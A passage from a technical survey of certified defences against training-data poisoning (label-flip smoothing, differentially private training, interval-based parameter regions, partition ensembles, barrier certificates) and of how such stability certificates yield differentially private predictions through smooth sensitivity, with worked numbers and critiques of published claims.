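Randomised smoothing trains on deliberately corrupted data. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, flip each training label with probability $q$ and ask which prediction would be most common over all the possible random flips. An attacker who changes a few labels only slightly changes the distribution of the noisy datasets, so a clear majority must survive. For two classes, if the majority prediction has a share $p$ of the vote, it stays the same for up to $r$ flipped labels, where

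$$r\le\frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)}.$$

With $q=0.3$, a 99% majority certifies four flips and a 99.99% majority certifies eleven. With $q=0.1$, a 99% majority certifies none. More noise lets a given majority certify more flips, but it also makes large majorities harder to obtain.

Certifying 100 flips at $q=0.3$ would require the minority share to be below about $10^{-30}$, which is too small to establish by training models on random labels and counting their predictions. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by using linear classifiers trained with a squared-error loss. The output of such a classifier is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound the minority share with a formula instead of sampling. The certificate is therefore deterministic, even though it describes a random procedure.

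On Dogfish, a task with 1,800 training photos of dogs and fish, flipping 23 labels was enough to change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions. The smoothed classifier was certified correct on 81.3% of test photos against the same number of flips. On CIFAR-10, it was certified correct on half the test images for up to 175 flips.

*Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) notes that other types of noise can protect against other types of poisoning. Adding noise to the images has given much weaker results. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest certificate reported for one such method on MNIST ones and sevens covered a total change equivalent to two pixels across all 13,007 training images.

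### Private training as a defence

Differentially private training also relies on noise. It limits how much replacing one record can change the probability of any outcome, usually to a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ plus a small allowance for failure. The limit compounds with each replacement, so replacing $n$ records can change a probability by a factor of at most $e^{n\lambda}$, ignoring the allowance.

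Suppose that $\lambda=0.1$ and that 1% of training runs on clean data would produce a model that misclassifies a certain image. With 10 replaced records, the share of such runs is at most 2.7%. The share is guaranteed to stay below half for up to 39 replacements, but for 50 the formula gives a bound of 148%, which guarantees nothing. With $\lambda=1$, the share is guaranteed to stay below half for only up to three replacements.

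This bound covers arbitrary replacements and needs no calculation of parameter regions. However, it describes the models that training might produce, so it does not show that the model the owner deployed is good. The owner also needs to know the 1% figure, and finding it may require many training runs. Strong privacy requires a lot of noise, which can reduce accuracy even when nobody has poisoned the data.

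### The MNIST comparison

Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with partition aggregation and label smoothing on MNIST with flipped labels. AGT has difficulty with ten classes, so they first reduced each image to 32 features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions where the images vary most. This step does not use the labels, so it does not weaken the guarantee.

The ensemble had higher certified accuracy than AGT at every budget. AGT beat smoothing only when few labels were flipped. AGT took a few seconds, while Sosnin and colleagues estimate about 20 hours for the ensemble of 3,000 models.

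Sosnin and colleagues copied the curves for the other two methods from the 2020 papers instead of running the methods themselves, and the curve they label as DPA actually shows SS-DPA. Their estimate of 20 hours assumes 0.4 minutes per model, but Levine and Feizi list 0.16 minutes for this ensemble. At that rate, the total is eight hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time to learn the shared image features, and the models can also train in parallel. AGT is still thousands of times faster for a single budget, but it needs a new run for each budget, while one set of votes gives the certificates for all budgets.

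The methods also used different image features. Smoothing used 30 features from a simple statistical method, and SS-DPA used a network trained to recognise how far an image had been rotated. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy on MNIST was below 60%, as Levine and Feizi note, so AGT's lead over it at small budgets may come more from better features or a better classifier than from tighter bounds. The ensemble's lead is harder to attribute to these differences, because a flipped label can change only one of the ensemble's votes, whereas in AGT its possible effects build up from one training step to the next.

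The methods also differ in which models an owner can certify. AGT can analyse a single model that the owner already trains, as long as the batches are large enough and any clipping is acceptable. An ensemble certificate covers only the ensemble, so the owner has to store and run thousands of models, and on CIFAR-10 the 50-model ensemble was only 70% accurate without any attack. A smoothing certificate likewise covers only the smoothed classifier. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* also distinguishes analysing a given training procedure from modifying the model or how it makes predictions.

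### Stronger ensembles since 2020

Ensemble methods have improved since the results in the MNIST comparison. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into smaller parts and uses each part in several models. An altered example reaches more models, but the total number of models rises in proportion. The attacker gains less because the models that share a part are fixed in advance, and some of them may already vote for the wrong class.

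*Run-Off Election* (2023) changes the voting instead. The two classes with the most votes go into a second round, in which each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Models whose top class was eliminated can still add votes to the correct class. The method gave larger certificates than both earlier ensembles, against attackers who can insert, delete or modify images. The comparison by Sosnin and colleagues includes neither improvement, so the best ensembles probably outperform AGT by more than it shows.

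There may be a limit to such gains. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $m$ clean examples to get a prediction right, no method can tolerate more than roughly $N/m$ poisoned examples in a dataset of size $N$. If this is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from models that need less data. The CIFAR-10 results fit this idea, since 1,000 models could each learn from about 50 labels by using features learned from unlabelled images.

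### Combining regions with ensembles

Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining AGT with ensembles. Partition aggregation assumes that a single change to a part can flip its model's vote, and AGT could sometimes prove that it takes more. In the example with eight votes against three, an attacker has to flip three votes. If AGT showed that each of the eight models would keep its vote after any two changes to its part, flipping three votes would take nine changes, and the certificate would rise from two changes to eight.

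The two methods are hard to combine because ensembles get large certificates from many models trained on little data each, while AGT needs large batches. In an ensemble of 3,000 models on MNIST, one flipped label affects about 5% of a model's training data, so the interval bounds would probably be too loose to certify anything. Using fewer models would help AGT but leave fewer votes for the ensemble's certificate.

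Ooi tried the combination in *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, a thesis supervised by Wicker at Imperial College London. Ooi treats it as exploratory, discusses its limitations and proposes a hybrid ensemble to balance robustness and accuracy. The thesis's main improvement came instead from certifying many test examples together.

Suppose three models classify three images, and each model is wrong about a different image. Every image has two correct votes, so an attacker who corrupts one model could change any one of the predictions, and certifying each prediction separately guarantees nothing. But the image that the corrupted model already got wrong keeps its two correct votes, so at least one of the three predictions stays correct. Ooi finds the worst attack on a whole set of test examples with a mixed-integer linear program. The method also works for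 finite aggregation and run-off elections. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, it certified up to 14% more test examples than separate certificates did.

### Barrier certificates

All the certificates discussed so far hold for every attack within their limits. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, ICML 2026) instead depends on sampling attacks. It uses barrier certificates from control theory, where engineers use them to prove that a machine will not enter an unsafe state. Here the state is the network's parameters $\theta$, and a state is unsafe if the model's accuracy is below a chosen threshold.

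A barrier is a function $B(\theta,t)$ of the parameters and the training step. For training that lasts $T$ steps, it must satisfy

$$B(\theta,0)\le1-\rho\ \text{ for every possible starting point},\qquad B(\theta,T)\ge1\ \text{ for every unsafe }\theta,$$
$$\mathbb E\big[B(\theta^{(t)},t)\,\big|\,\theta^{(t-1)}\big]\le B(\theta^{(t-1)},t-1).$$

The last condition must hold for all poisoning that changes each example by at most a radius $\delta$. It means the barrier's expected value never rises, whatever randomness training involves. If $\rho=0.95$, the barrier starts at 0.05 or less, so its expected final value is also at most 0.05. As long as $B$ is never negative, it can reach 1 in at most 5% of runs, so at least 95% of runs end with a safe model.

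Proving these conditions for all parameters and all allowed attacks would give a guarantee that holds against the worst allowed attack, as AGT's does, and also covers the random starting points and data orders that AGT excludes. But nobody knows how to do this for a network with millions of parameters. Taheri and Zamani instead train a second neural network to act as the barrier and check it on a sample of poisoned training runs.

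An earlier version of the method shows how this works in practice. Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, use a simpler barrier that must stay at or below zero throughout training. They train it on one set of poisoned runs and check it on $\hat N$ new ones. If no check fails, then with confidence $1-\beta$ the conditions fail in at most a share $v$ of all scenarios from the same source, provided that

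$$\hat N\ge\frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-v)}.$$

For example, 1,800 new runs without a failure limit the violation rate to about 0.5% with 99.99% confidence.

The following results are for this 2025 method, not the ICML version, which was also tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photos of house numbers). The limits apply to each image. A "per pixel" limit caps the change in any one pixel, and a "Euclidean" limit caps the overall distance between the original and altered images.

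| Dataset and network | Images altered | Accuracy to maintain | Certified limit | Largest change survived in samples | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 100% | 90% | 0.13 per pixel | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| SVHN, fully connected | 10% | 80% | 0.23 per pixel | 0.25 | 0.6% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 90% | 75% | 0.92 Euclidean | 1.21 | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 20% | 70% | 0.52 Euclidean | 0.61 | 1.5% |

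These limits are far larger than those of deterministic methods. FullCert certified 60% accuracy on MNIST ones and sevens with changes of 0.0001 per pixel, 1,300 times smaller than the MNIST limit here. The ResNets have about 11 million parameters, far more than any network that AGT has tracked through a full training run. The certificate also applies to accuracy on the whole test set, so it does not lose tightness by treating each test example separately.

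In exchange, the method gives up the guarantee against the worst attack. The sampled runs used particular attack algorithms, and the violation rate applies to scenarios drawn the same way. A real attacker looks for a scenario that works rather than drawing one at random. Suppose an attacker may flip two of 128 labels and only one of the 8,128 possible pairs does serious damage. A random sample of 700 pairs would miss that pair about 92% of the time, but a sound deterministic certificate would have to account for it.

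This undermines Taheri and colleagues' claim that the certificate needs no knowledge of the attack and covers worst-case poisoning. Their proof allows violations in a small share of the sampled distribution. They also say the certificate holds for any share of altered images, but each experiment sampled runs with a fixed share, such as 10% in the SVHN backdoor test. The certified limits are close to the largest changes withstood in the sampled runs, but that only shows that the limits are tight for the sampled attacks. A more effective attack might succeed with smaller changes.

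It is also unclear how much the barrier adds when its conditions are only checked on samples. An owner could train 1,800 models on data poisoned within the limit and measure their accuracy. If none fell below the threshold, the same formula would bound the failure rate at 0.5% with 99.99% confidence, without a barrier.

Taheri and colleagues report larger certified limits for their barrier method than for RAB, a smoothing method for backdoors. For 80% accuracy on MNIST, their limit is 0.15 and RAB's is 0.10. For 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the limits are 0.12 and 0.05. However, the barrier method gives a weaker guarantee because it relies on a random sample of attacks. In smoothing, the defender adds random noise, and the certificate holds for every attack within the limit, apart from a small chance of error if the defender estimates the votes by sampling.

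The computation required is hard to judge. The MNIST experiment used 5,800 training runs, and the listed time is 53 minutes on a laptop, or about half a second per run. That is too short to train a network of 1.2 million parameters on the full dataset, so either the listed time excludes most of the training or the runs were much smaller than usual.

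## How stable predictions become a privacy guarantee

A poisoning certificate shows that nobody could have changed a prediction by altering up to n training records. This matters for privacy too, because if a hospital's model gives the same answer whatever one patient's record contains, the answer reveals nothing about that record. However, whether a prediction is stable also depends on the data, so an observer who can tell which predictions are stable may still learn something. Differential privacy accounts for both the prediction and its stability, and Wicker and colleagues use parameter regions to achieve it with less noise.

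### Differential privacy

Two datasets are neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one record. A randomised algorithm $R$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D'$ and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[R(\mathcal D)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[R(\mathcal D')\in O]+\delta.$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the privacy loss and $\delta$ allows a small chance of failure. They are unrelated to the feature changes and gradients that share these letters. With $\delta=0$, the guarantee is called pure. Suppose an output has a 10% probability when the data include your real record. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, its probability with any other record in your place is between 9% and 11%. With $\epsilon=1$, it is between 4% and 27%.

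The definition covers all pairs of neighbouring datasets, not only those that include the owner's actual dataset. Differential privacy is therefore a property of an algorithm, not of a single output or dataset.

In private training, the training algorithm itself satisfies differential privacy. The standard method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. The owner can then publish the model and let people query it without limit, because nothing computed from the model can reveal more about the training data than the model itself does.

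Private prediction keeps the model secret and adds noise to each answer. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) gives two reasons for it. For some basic learning problems, an accurate private model needs much more data than an ordinary one, and many applications don't need to expose the model at all. The owner can train the model normally and choose the noise level later, but each answer weakens the overall privacy guarantee.

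### Global, local and smooth sensitivity

The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the answer. The global sensitivity of a function $f$ is the largest change between any two neighbouring datasets:

$$GS=\max_{\mathcal D,\mathcal D'\text{ neighbours}}|f(\mathcal D)-f(\mathcal D')|.$$

Adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $GS/\epsilon$, where $GS$ is the global sensitivity, gives pure $\epsilon$-differential privacy. For a yes/no prediction, coded as 1 or 0, the global sensitivity is 1 because there is some dataset where one record changes the answer. The owner therefore adds Laplace noise of scale $1/\epsilon$ to the prediction and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

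This noise is the same for a borderline case and for one that no realistic change could affect. The local sensitivity $LS(\mathcal D)$ is the largest change in the answer between the actual dataset and any of its neighbours, and it is often much smaller than the global sensitivity. But Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011, first presented in 2007) use the median to show, in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, that noise scaled to the local sensitivity can leak information. For example, if values must lie between 0 and 100, the dataset 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 has a median of 0. Changing any one value leaves the median at 0, so the local sensitivity is 0 and the owner adds no noise. The neighbouring dataset 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 also has a median of 0, but changing one of its zeros to 100 moves the median to 100. Its local sensitivity is therefore 100, and the owner adds a lot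 of noise. Anyone who sees an answer other than 0 can rule out the first dataset.

The noise scale therefore has to change slowly from one dataset to the next. Nissim and colleagues call a function $S$ a β-smooth upper bound if, for all neighbours,

$$S(\mathcal D)\ge LS(\mathcal D)\qquad\text{and}\qquad S(\mathcal D)\le e^{\beta}S(\mathcal D').$$

The smallest such function is the smooth sensitivity. Let $A^k(\mathcal D)$ be the largest local sensitivity of any dataset that differs from $\mathcal D$ in at most $k$ records. Then

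$$SS^{\beta}(\mathcal D)=\max_{k\ge0}\;e^{-\beta k}A^k(\mathcal D).$$

A dangerous dataset counts fully if it is the owner's own and less the further away it is. In the median example, the first dataset has a smooth sensitivity of at least $100e^{-\beta}$, because a dataset with a local sensitivity of 100 is one step away. (The papers on parameter regions start the maximum at $k=1$, which can lower the result by at most a factor of $e^{-\beta}$.)

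Nissim and colleagues prove that two kinds of noise give differential privacy when scaled to any β-smooth upper bound $S$. Cauchy noise of scale $6S/\epsilon$ gives pure $\epsilon$-differential privacy if $\beta\le\epsilon/6$. Laplace noise of scale $2S/\epsilon$ gives $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if $\beta\le\epsilon/(2\ln(2/\delta))$. The Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails, so it produces very large values more often. A pure guarantee requires such tails because, when the scale differs between neighbours, the ratio of two Laplace densities grows without limit far from the centre, whereas the ratio of two Cauchy densities stays bounded. Hladík and Tětek have since developed PolyPlace, another noise distribution for smooth sensitivity, which has the Laplace distribution as a limiting case.

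### From a certificate to a noise scale

Computing the smooth sensitivity of a neural network's prediction exactly would mean examining every dataset at every distance. A certificate of stability gives an upper bound instead. If a yes/no prediction is certified stable under n substitutions, then

$$SS^{\beta}(\mathcal D)\le e^{-\beta n}.$$

To prove this, take any dataset $\tilde{\mathcal D}$ that differs from $\mathcal D$ in $k\le n-1$ records. Its neighbours differ from $\mathcal D$ in at most $k+1\le n$ records. The certificate covers $\tilde{\mathcal D}$ and its neighbours, so they all give the same prediction and the local sensitivity of $\tilde{\mathcal D}$ is zero. Hence $A^k(\mathcal D)=0$ for every $k<n$. For $k\ge n$, $A^k(\mathcal D)$ is at most 1 because a yes/no answer cannot change by more, so no remaining term exceeds $e^{-\beta n}$.

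The owner computes parameter regions for several budgets under the substitution rule, which requires clipped gradients. For each query, the owner finds the largest budget $n$ at which the prediction is certified stable, then adds Cauchy noise of scale $6e^{-\beta n}/\epsilon$.

With $\epsilon=1$ and $\beta=1/6$, the scale is $6e^{-n/6}$. The noise flips the answer if it exceeds 0.5 in the wrong direction, which happens with probability

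$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{0.5}{6e^{-n/6}}\right).$$

| Certified substitutions n | Bound on smooth sensitivity | Cauchy scale | Chance of a flipped answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 2.6 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.1 | 37% |
| 13 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.036 | 0.21 | 13% |
| 30 | 0.0067 | 0.040 | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.00024 | 0.0014 | 0.1% |

Laplace noise of scale 1 flips the answer 30% of the time, whatever the prediction, so the certificate helps only when n is about 13 or more, and an uncertified prediction becomes little better than a coin toss. The owner cannot switch to Laplace noise for just the uncertified predictions, because the choice of noise would then depend on the data.

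*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) works out when Cauchy noise scaled to smooth sensitivity gives smaller errors than Laplace noise scaled to global sensitivity. Even at the most favourable confidence level, the smooth sensitivity must be below 0.117 times the global sensitivity. The yes/no example is close to this best case, since its bound falls below 0.117 at n = 13. At higher confidence levels, the Cauchy distribution's heavy tails make the requirement stricter.

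They also extend the method to predictions that are numbers. The region for budget $k$ limits the prediction to an interval $[y_L^k,y_U^k]$. A dataset at distance $k$ gives a prediction in this interval, and its neighbours give predictions in the interval for $k+1$, so

$$A^k(\mathcal D)\le\max\big(y_U^{k+1}-y_L^k,\;y_U^k-y_L^{k+1}\big).$$

Suppose a model predicts 2.0, and the intervals are [1.9, 2.2] for one substitution and [1.7, 2.5] for two. The local sensitivity is then at most 0.2 at distance 0 and 0.6 at distance 1. With $\beta=1/6$, the discounted values are 0.2 and 0.51, and the owner repeats the calculation for larger distances. Clipping keeps the regions bounded even if every record changes, so the noise can be finite for models whose outputs have no known limit, whereas noise scaled to global sensitivity would be infinite for these models.

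### Does the noise scale change slowly enough?

The certificate gives an upper bound on the smooth sensitivity, but the privacy theorem also requires that bound to be smooth. Nissim and colleagues warn that some approximations to smooth sensitivity might leak information, and accept only smooth ones. Sosnin and colleagues write that any upper bound on the smooth sensitivity can set the noise, which is not true in general.

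Let $c(\mathcal D)$ be the largest budget at which the prediction is certified for the dataset $\mathcal D$. The noise is proportional to $e^{-\beta c(\mathcal D)}$, so the condition holds if $c$ differs by at most 1 between neighbours. The true number of substitutions that a prediction can withstand has this property, because every dataset within $n-1$ substitutions of $\mathcal D'$ is within $n$ substitutions of its neighbour $\mathcal D$. A sound certificate may not, because it can be looser for one dataset than for its neighbour.

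Ghitu and Wicker state that the smoothness condition holds when the owner computes a region for every budget, but they give the key step in a single line. The argument below fills in that step for plain intervals; it is a reconstruction, not a published proof. The claim is that the region for $\mathcal D'$ with budget $n-1$ always lies inside the region for $\mathcal D$ with budget $n$.

Both regions start as the same point. Suppose that the region for $\mathcal D'$ lies inside the region for $\mathcal D$ before some training step. Since the order of the data is fixed, the two batches differ in at most one example. Interval arithmetic never gives wider results for narrower inputs, so for every shared example, the gradient limits computed for $\mathcal D'$ lie within those computed for $\mathcal D$. For $\mathcal D'$, the upper limit on the sum of the gradients is the sum of the $b-n+1$ largest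 gradient limits and $n-1$ copies of κ. Replacing one of those gradient limits with κ cannot lower this sum, because clipping keeps every gradient limit at or below κ. If the example that differs is among them, we replace its limit. The new sum contains $b-n$ limits from shared examples and $n$ copies of κ, so the upper limit for $\mathcal D$ is at least as large. The lower limits work the same way, so the regions are still nested after the step.

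The bounds on the prediction are then nested too. If the prediction is certified for $\mathcal D$ with budget $n$, it is certified for $\mathcal D'$ with budget $n-1$, and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. So $c$ differs by at most 1 between them, and interval certificates meet the condition if the owner computes one for every budget. The condition still holds if the owner stops at some largest budget, such as 100, because capping $c$ cannot increase this difference.

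### Skipped budgets and solver timeouts

Each budget needs its own training run, so owners may want to skip some. Wicker and colleagues find that about ten budgets capture most of the benefit, and recommend choosing more small values than large ones. For each skipped budget, Ghitu and Wicker use the sensitivity bound from the next larger budget. They show that this still gives an upper bound on the smooth sensitivity, but they don't show that the bound is itself smooth.

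Running only some of the budgets can break the privacy guarantee. Suppose the owner runs only budgets 20 and 50, and that a full set of runs would certify the prediction up to 50 for $\mathcal D$ and up to 49 for its neighbour $\mathcal D'$. The owner would use n = 50 for $\mathcal D$ but only n = 20 for $\mathcal D'$. In the worked example, the chance of a flipped answer is then 0.09% for $\mathcal D$ and 13% for $\mathcal D'$. The ratio is about 140, while $\epsilon=1$ allows only 2.7. The true privacy loss for this pair is about 4.9.

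Such pairs exist whenever the full set of runs would certify some dataset up to 50 and another of the same size only up to a smaller number. If we change records one at a time to turn the first dataset into the second, $c$ changes by at most 1 per step, so it must go from 50 to 49 at some step. Differential privacy has to hold for that pair too, even if the owner's actual data is far from it. This failure follows from the definitions and doesn't mean that the private answers in any particular experiment leaked something.

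Mixed-integer solvers cause a different problem. A solver that reaches its time limit returns a valid bound, but how loose it is depends on how far the search got. The search may get further for one dataset than for its neighbour, so $c$ could jump even if the owner runs every budget. Sosnin and colleagues used solver-based bounds, with a time limit of one hour per problem, for some of their smooth-sensitivity maps.

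The argument can also fail with CROWN's linear bounds, because narrower inputs do not always give tighter results. A common version uses either $y=x$ or $y=0$ as the lower bound for a ReLU, depending on which end of its input interval is further from zero. Suppose a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x$, which is never negative. For $x$ between −1 and 1.1, this version uses $y=x$, which gives the exact lower limit of 0. For the narrower range from −1 to 0.9, it uses $y=0$, which gives a looser limit of −0.9. Soundness does not guarantee nested regions, so Ghitu and Wicker's statement that smoothness holds for any sound box is too broad.

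### Slack in the constants and the doubled exponent

For yes/no predictions, the noise gives stronger privacy than the general theorem guarantees. The theorem allows both the answer and the noise scale to change between neighbouring datasets, but here only one of them can change. If two neighbouring datasets lead to different predictions, neither prediction is certified for even one substitution, so both get noise of the same scale.

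Moving the centre of a Cauchy distribution by $d$ times its scale changes its density by at most a factor of $e^{d}$ at any point. Multiplying the scale by $e^{r}$, for $r>0$, changes the density by at most a factor of $e^{r}$. With a scale of $6e^{-\beta n}/\epsilon$ and $\beta=\epsilon/6$, either change therefore adds at most $\epsilon/6$ to the privacy loss. In the worked example, if the owner runs every budget, the true privacy loss is at most 1/6 instead of 1. Gaps of up to six between budgets would also be safe, because they multiply the scale by at most $e^{\epsilon}$ between neighbours, but the gap of 30 in the failure above is far too wide.

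The two papers bound the smooth sensitivity with different exponential factors. Wicker and colleagues use $e^{-2\beta k}$, and the later paper by Sosnin and colleagues uses $e^{-\beta n}$. The earlier paper does not explain the factor of 2, but it probably counts each substitution as two changes, because its regions allow $k$ removals and $k$ additions at once. Under that count, removing $k+1$ records is only $k+1$ changes, and the region does not cover it. The certificate would then hold for a distance of $k$, not $2k$. The later paper measures distance in substitutions, so its exponent for $n$ substitutions is $-\beta n$.

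At n = 20 in the worked example, doubling the exponent reduces the noise by a factor of 28 and the rate of flipped answers from 13% to 0.5%. For yes/no predictions, this does not by itself break the privacy guarantee, because the noise scale still changes by at most $e^{\epsilon/3}$ between neighbours. However, that follows from slack in the constants, not from the theorem the paper cites. Doubling the exponent also reduces the largest safe gap between budgets from six to three.

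### Tighter accounting for a fixed amount of noise

Wicker and colleagues also use certificates to calculate a smaller privacy loss $\epsilon^S$ for stable predictions. The owner still adds Laplace noise of scale $1/\epsilon$ to every answer, as with global sensitivity.

The derivation asks which $\epsilon^S$ would lead the smooth-sensitivity method to use exactly this amount of noise. That method uses a scale of $2S/\epsilon^S$, so

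$$\frac1\epsilon=\frac{2S}{\epsilon^S},\qquad\text{or}\qquad\epsilon^S=2\epsilon S.$$

With the doubled exponent, $S=e^{-2\beta k}$, where $k$ is the first budget at which the prediction is not certified. Write $L=\ln(2/\delta)$. The Laplace version allows $\beta=\epsilon^S/(2L)$, and substituting this gives

$$\epsilon^S=2\epsilon\,e^{-k\epsilon^S/L}.$$

The unknown is on both sides. Setting $u=k\epsilon^S/L$ turns the equation into

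$$u\,e^{u}=\frac{2\epsilon k}{L}.$$

The Lambert W function is the inverse of $u\,e^{u}$, so $u=W(2\epsilon k/L)$ and

$$\epsilon^S=\frac{L}{k}\,W\!\left(\frac{2\epsilon k}{L}\right).$$

For $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, this gives $\epsilon^S=0.67$ at k = 20 and 0.40 at k = 50. With the exponent $\beta n$ from the later paper, the same derivation gives 0.93 and 0.59. For small k, the formula gives values above 1, so the ordinary guarantee is better.

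### What a privacy loss for one prediction means

The value $\epsilon^S$ depends on the training data and the query, and is not a differential privacy guarantee in the usual sense. The algorithm adds the same noise on every dataset. If two neighbouring datasets give different predictions, the noisy numbers have a privacy loss of $\epsilon$. Publishing only "yes" or "no" lowers the loss slightly, to 0.83 for $\epsilon=1$. It would therefore be wrong to advertise the algorithm as having a loss of 0.40, however stable the predictions on the actual data are.

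If a prediction is stable under one substitution, the owner's dataset and all its neighbours give the same prediction with the same noise. Their answers therefore have the same distribution, and the privacy loss between the dataset and any neighbour is zero. Wicker and colleagues describe their certificates as local certificates of $\epsilon=0$ privacy, where "local" means specific to a given prediction. The theorem's $\epsilon^S$ lies between this local loss of zero and the worst-case loss of $\epsilon$.

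The derivation has a gap because it matches the two noise scales on only one dataset. On a neighbouring dataset with a different $k$, the smooth-sensitivity method with the same $\epsilon^S$ would use a different scale, but the owner's algorithm keeps the scale at $1/\epsilon$. The privacy theorem for smooth sensitivity therefore does not apply to the owner's algorithm.

Publishing $\epsilon^S$ can also leak information. If one record changes the certified budget from 50 to 49, $\epsilon^S$ changes too, and an observer who knows all the other records could learn something about that one. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) addresses a similar problem for ensembles that vote with noise. Bounds computed from private data may leak information, so the paper releases them through a differentially private mechanism based on smooth sensitivity.

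Nissim and colleagues point out that a smooth noise scale is insensitive to any one record, so the owner can reveal it accurately with little extra noise. The same approach works for the noise scale here. When $c$ changes by at most 1 between neighbours, the owner can publish it with Laplace noise of scale 2, which adds 0.5 to the privacy loss. The published budget would be off by two on average. If the owner skipped budgets, $c$ could change by more than 1 and would need more noise.

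### Many queries

Each of these guarantees covers a single answer. If each of $T$ answers is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-private, together they are $(T\epsilon,T\delta)$-private, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. The guarantee weakens with each answer even when somebody repeats the same question, because the fresh noise added each time would eventually average out.

The owner therefore has to limit the number of queries or add more noise to each answer. In the prediction-sensitivity method from *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020), the owner sets a budget of B queries in advance and scales the noise in proportion to B. The guarantee weakens if the owner answers more than B queries.

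Splitting the privacy budget over many answers means each prediction must be much more stable. With the constants from the worked example, a single answer at $\epsilon=1$ has at most a 1% chance of being flipped if the prediction withstands 36 substitutions. If a total privacy loss of 1 is split over 1,000 answers, each answer gets $\epsilon=0.001$, and its prediction must withstand about 77,000 substitutions to keep the same 1% bound. The smaller $\epsilon$ increases the initial noise and makes the noise fall more slowly as the number of certified substitutions grows.

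Advanced composition gives a better total when the individual losses are small. For $T$ answers that each have a pure guarantee of $\epsilon_0$, the total loss is at most

$$\epsilon_0\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}+T\epsilon_0\big(e^{\epsilon_0}-1\big),$$

with a failure probability of $\delta$. For 1,000 answers at $\epsilon_0=0.01$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, this gives 1.6 instead of 10. The main term grows with the square root of the number of queries. Yan (2026), in *Private Prediction via Shrinkage*, shows that predictors built for a stream of queries can reduce this dependence to a power of $\log T$. These are specially designed learning algorithms, so the result does not carry over to noise added to an ordinary neural network.

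Training on a random sample can also strengthen the guarantee, because most records then have no influence at all. If the model uses a fraction $q$ of the records and its answer has a pure guarantee of $\epsilon_b$ for the sample, Ghitu and Wicker show that the guarantee for the full dataset is

$$\ln\big(1+q(e^{\epsilon_b}-1)\big).$$

With $q=0.1$ and $\epsilon_b=1$, this is 0.16 for one query. If the same sample serves ten queries, the owner has to add up their privacy losses before applying the formula, because the answers all depend on the same random choice of records. The total is 7.7 rather than $10 \times 0.16 = 1.6$. A smaller training set also tends to give looser regions.

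Releasing the model removes the limit on queries. Ghitu and Wicker treat the parameters as the prediction, so the parameter regions directly bound how far each parameter can move. Adding noise to the trained parameters before publishing them turns the method into private training. The limits for all the parameters add up, and for a model with $p$ parameters the Cauchy version requires $\beta\le\epsilon/(6p)$. With 18 parameters and $\epsilon=1$, a dataset must be 75 substitutions away before its weight in the smooth sensitivity halves. This approach therefore suits small models, or a small trainable part on top of a large pretrained one.

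### General links between robustness and privacy

As the comparison with private training showed, differential privacy gives some protection against poisoning. In the other direction, *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023), by Hilal Asi, Jonathan Ullman and Lydia Zakynthinou, gives a transformation that turns any robust estimator into one with pure differential privacy. For low-dimensional problems, they find that the lowest possible error is essentially the same under $\epsilon$-differential privacy as when an attacker can corrupt about $1/\epsilon$ records.

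For a yes/no prediction, the link is simple enough to write down directly, without Cauchy noise. Suppose the owner runs every budget, so that $c$ changes by at most 1 between neighbours, and flips the answer with probability

$$\frac{e^{-\epsilon c}}{1+e^{\epsilon}}.$$

If two neighbours give the same prediction, their chances of a flipped answer differ by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. If they give different predictions, $c=0$ for both, and one dataset gives "yes" with probability $e^{\epsilon}/(1+e^{\epsilon})$ and the other with probability $1/(1+e^{\epsilon})$, which is again a ratio of $e^{\epsilon}$. The rule is therefore $\epsilon$-differentially private. At $\epsilon=1$, it flips 27% of uncertified answers, 10% of those certified for one substitution and 0.2% of those certified for five. The published Cauchy method flips 44% of answers certified for five.

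General transformations often require computing how many records would have to change before the answer changes, which is usually infeasible for a neural network. Parameter regions give a lower bound on that number that can be computed in practice. If the bound is loose, the owner has to add more noise than necessary, which reduces accuracy. A bound that jumps between neighbouring datasets weakens privacy, even if every certificate is correct.

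## Experiments on private prediction and data deletion

A certificate reduces the noise needed only if it covers many substitutions. For yes/no answers, Laplace noise scaled to the global sensitivity flips 1% of predictions at ε = 7.8. Cauchy noise scaled to a certified bound gives the same error rate at ε = 0.78 if the prediction is certified for 48 substitutions, or for 24 with the doubled exponent. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how many of a good model's predictions can be certified for this many substitutions.

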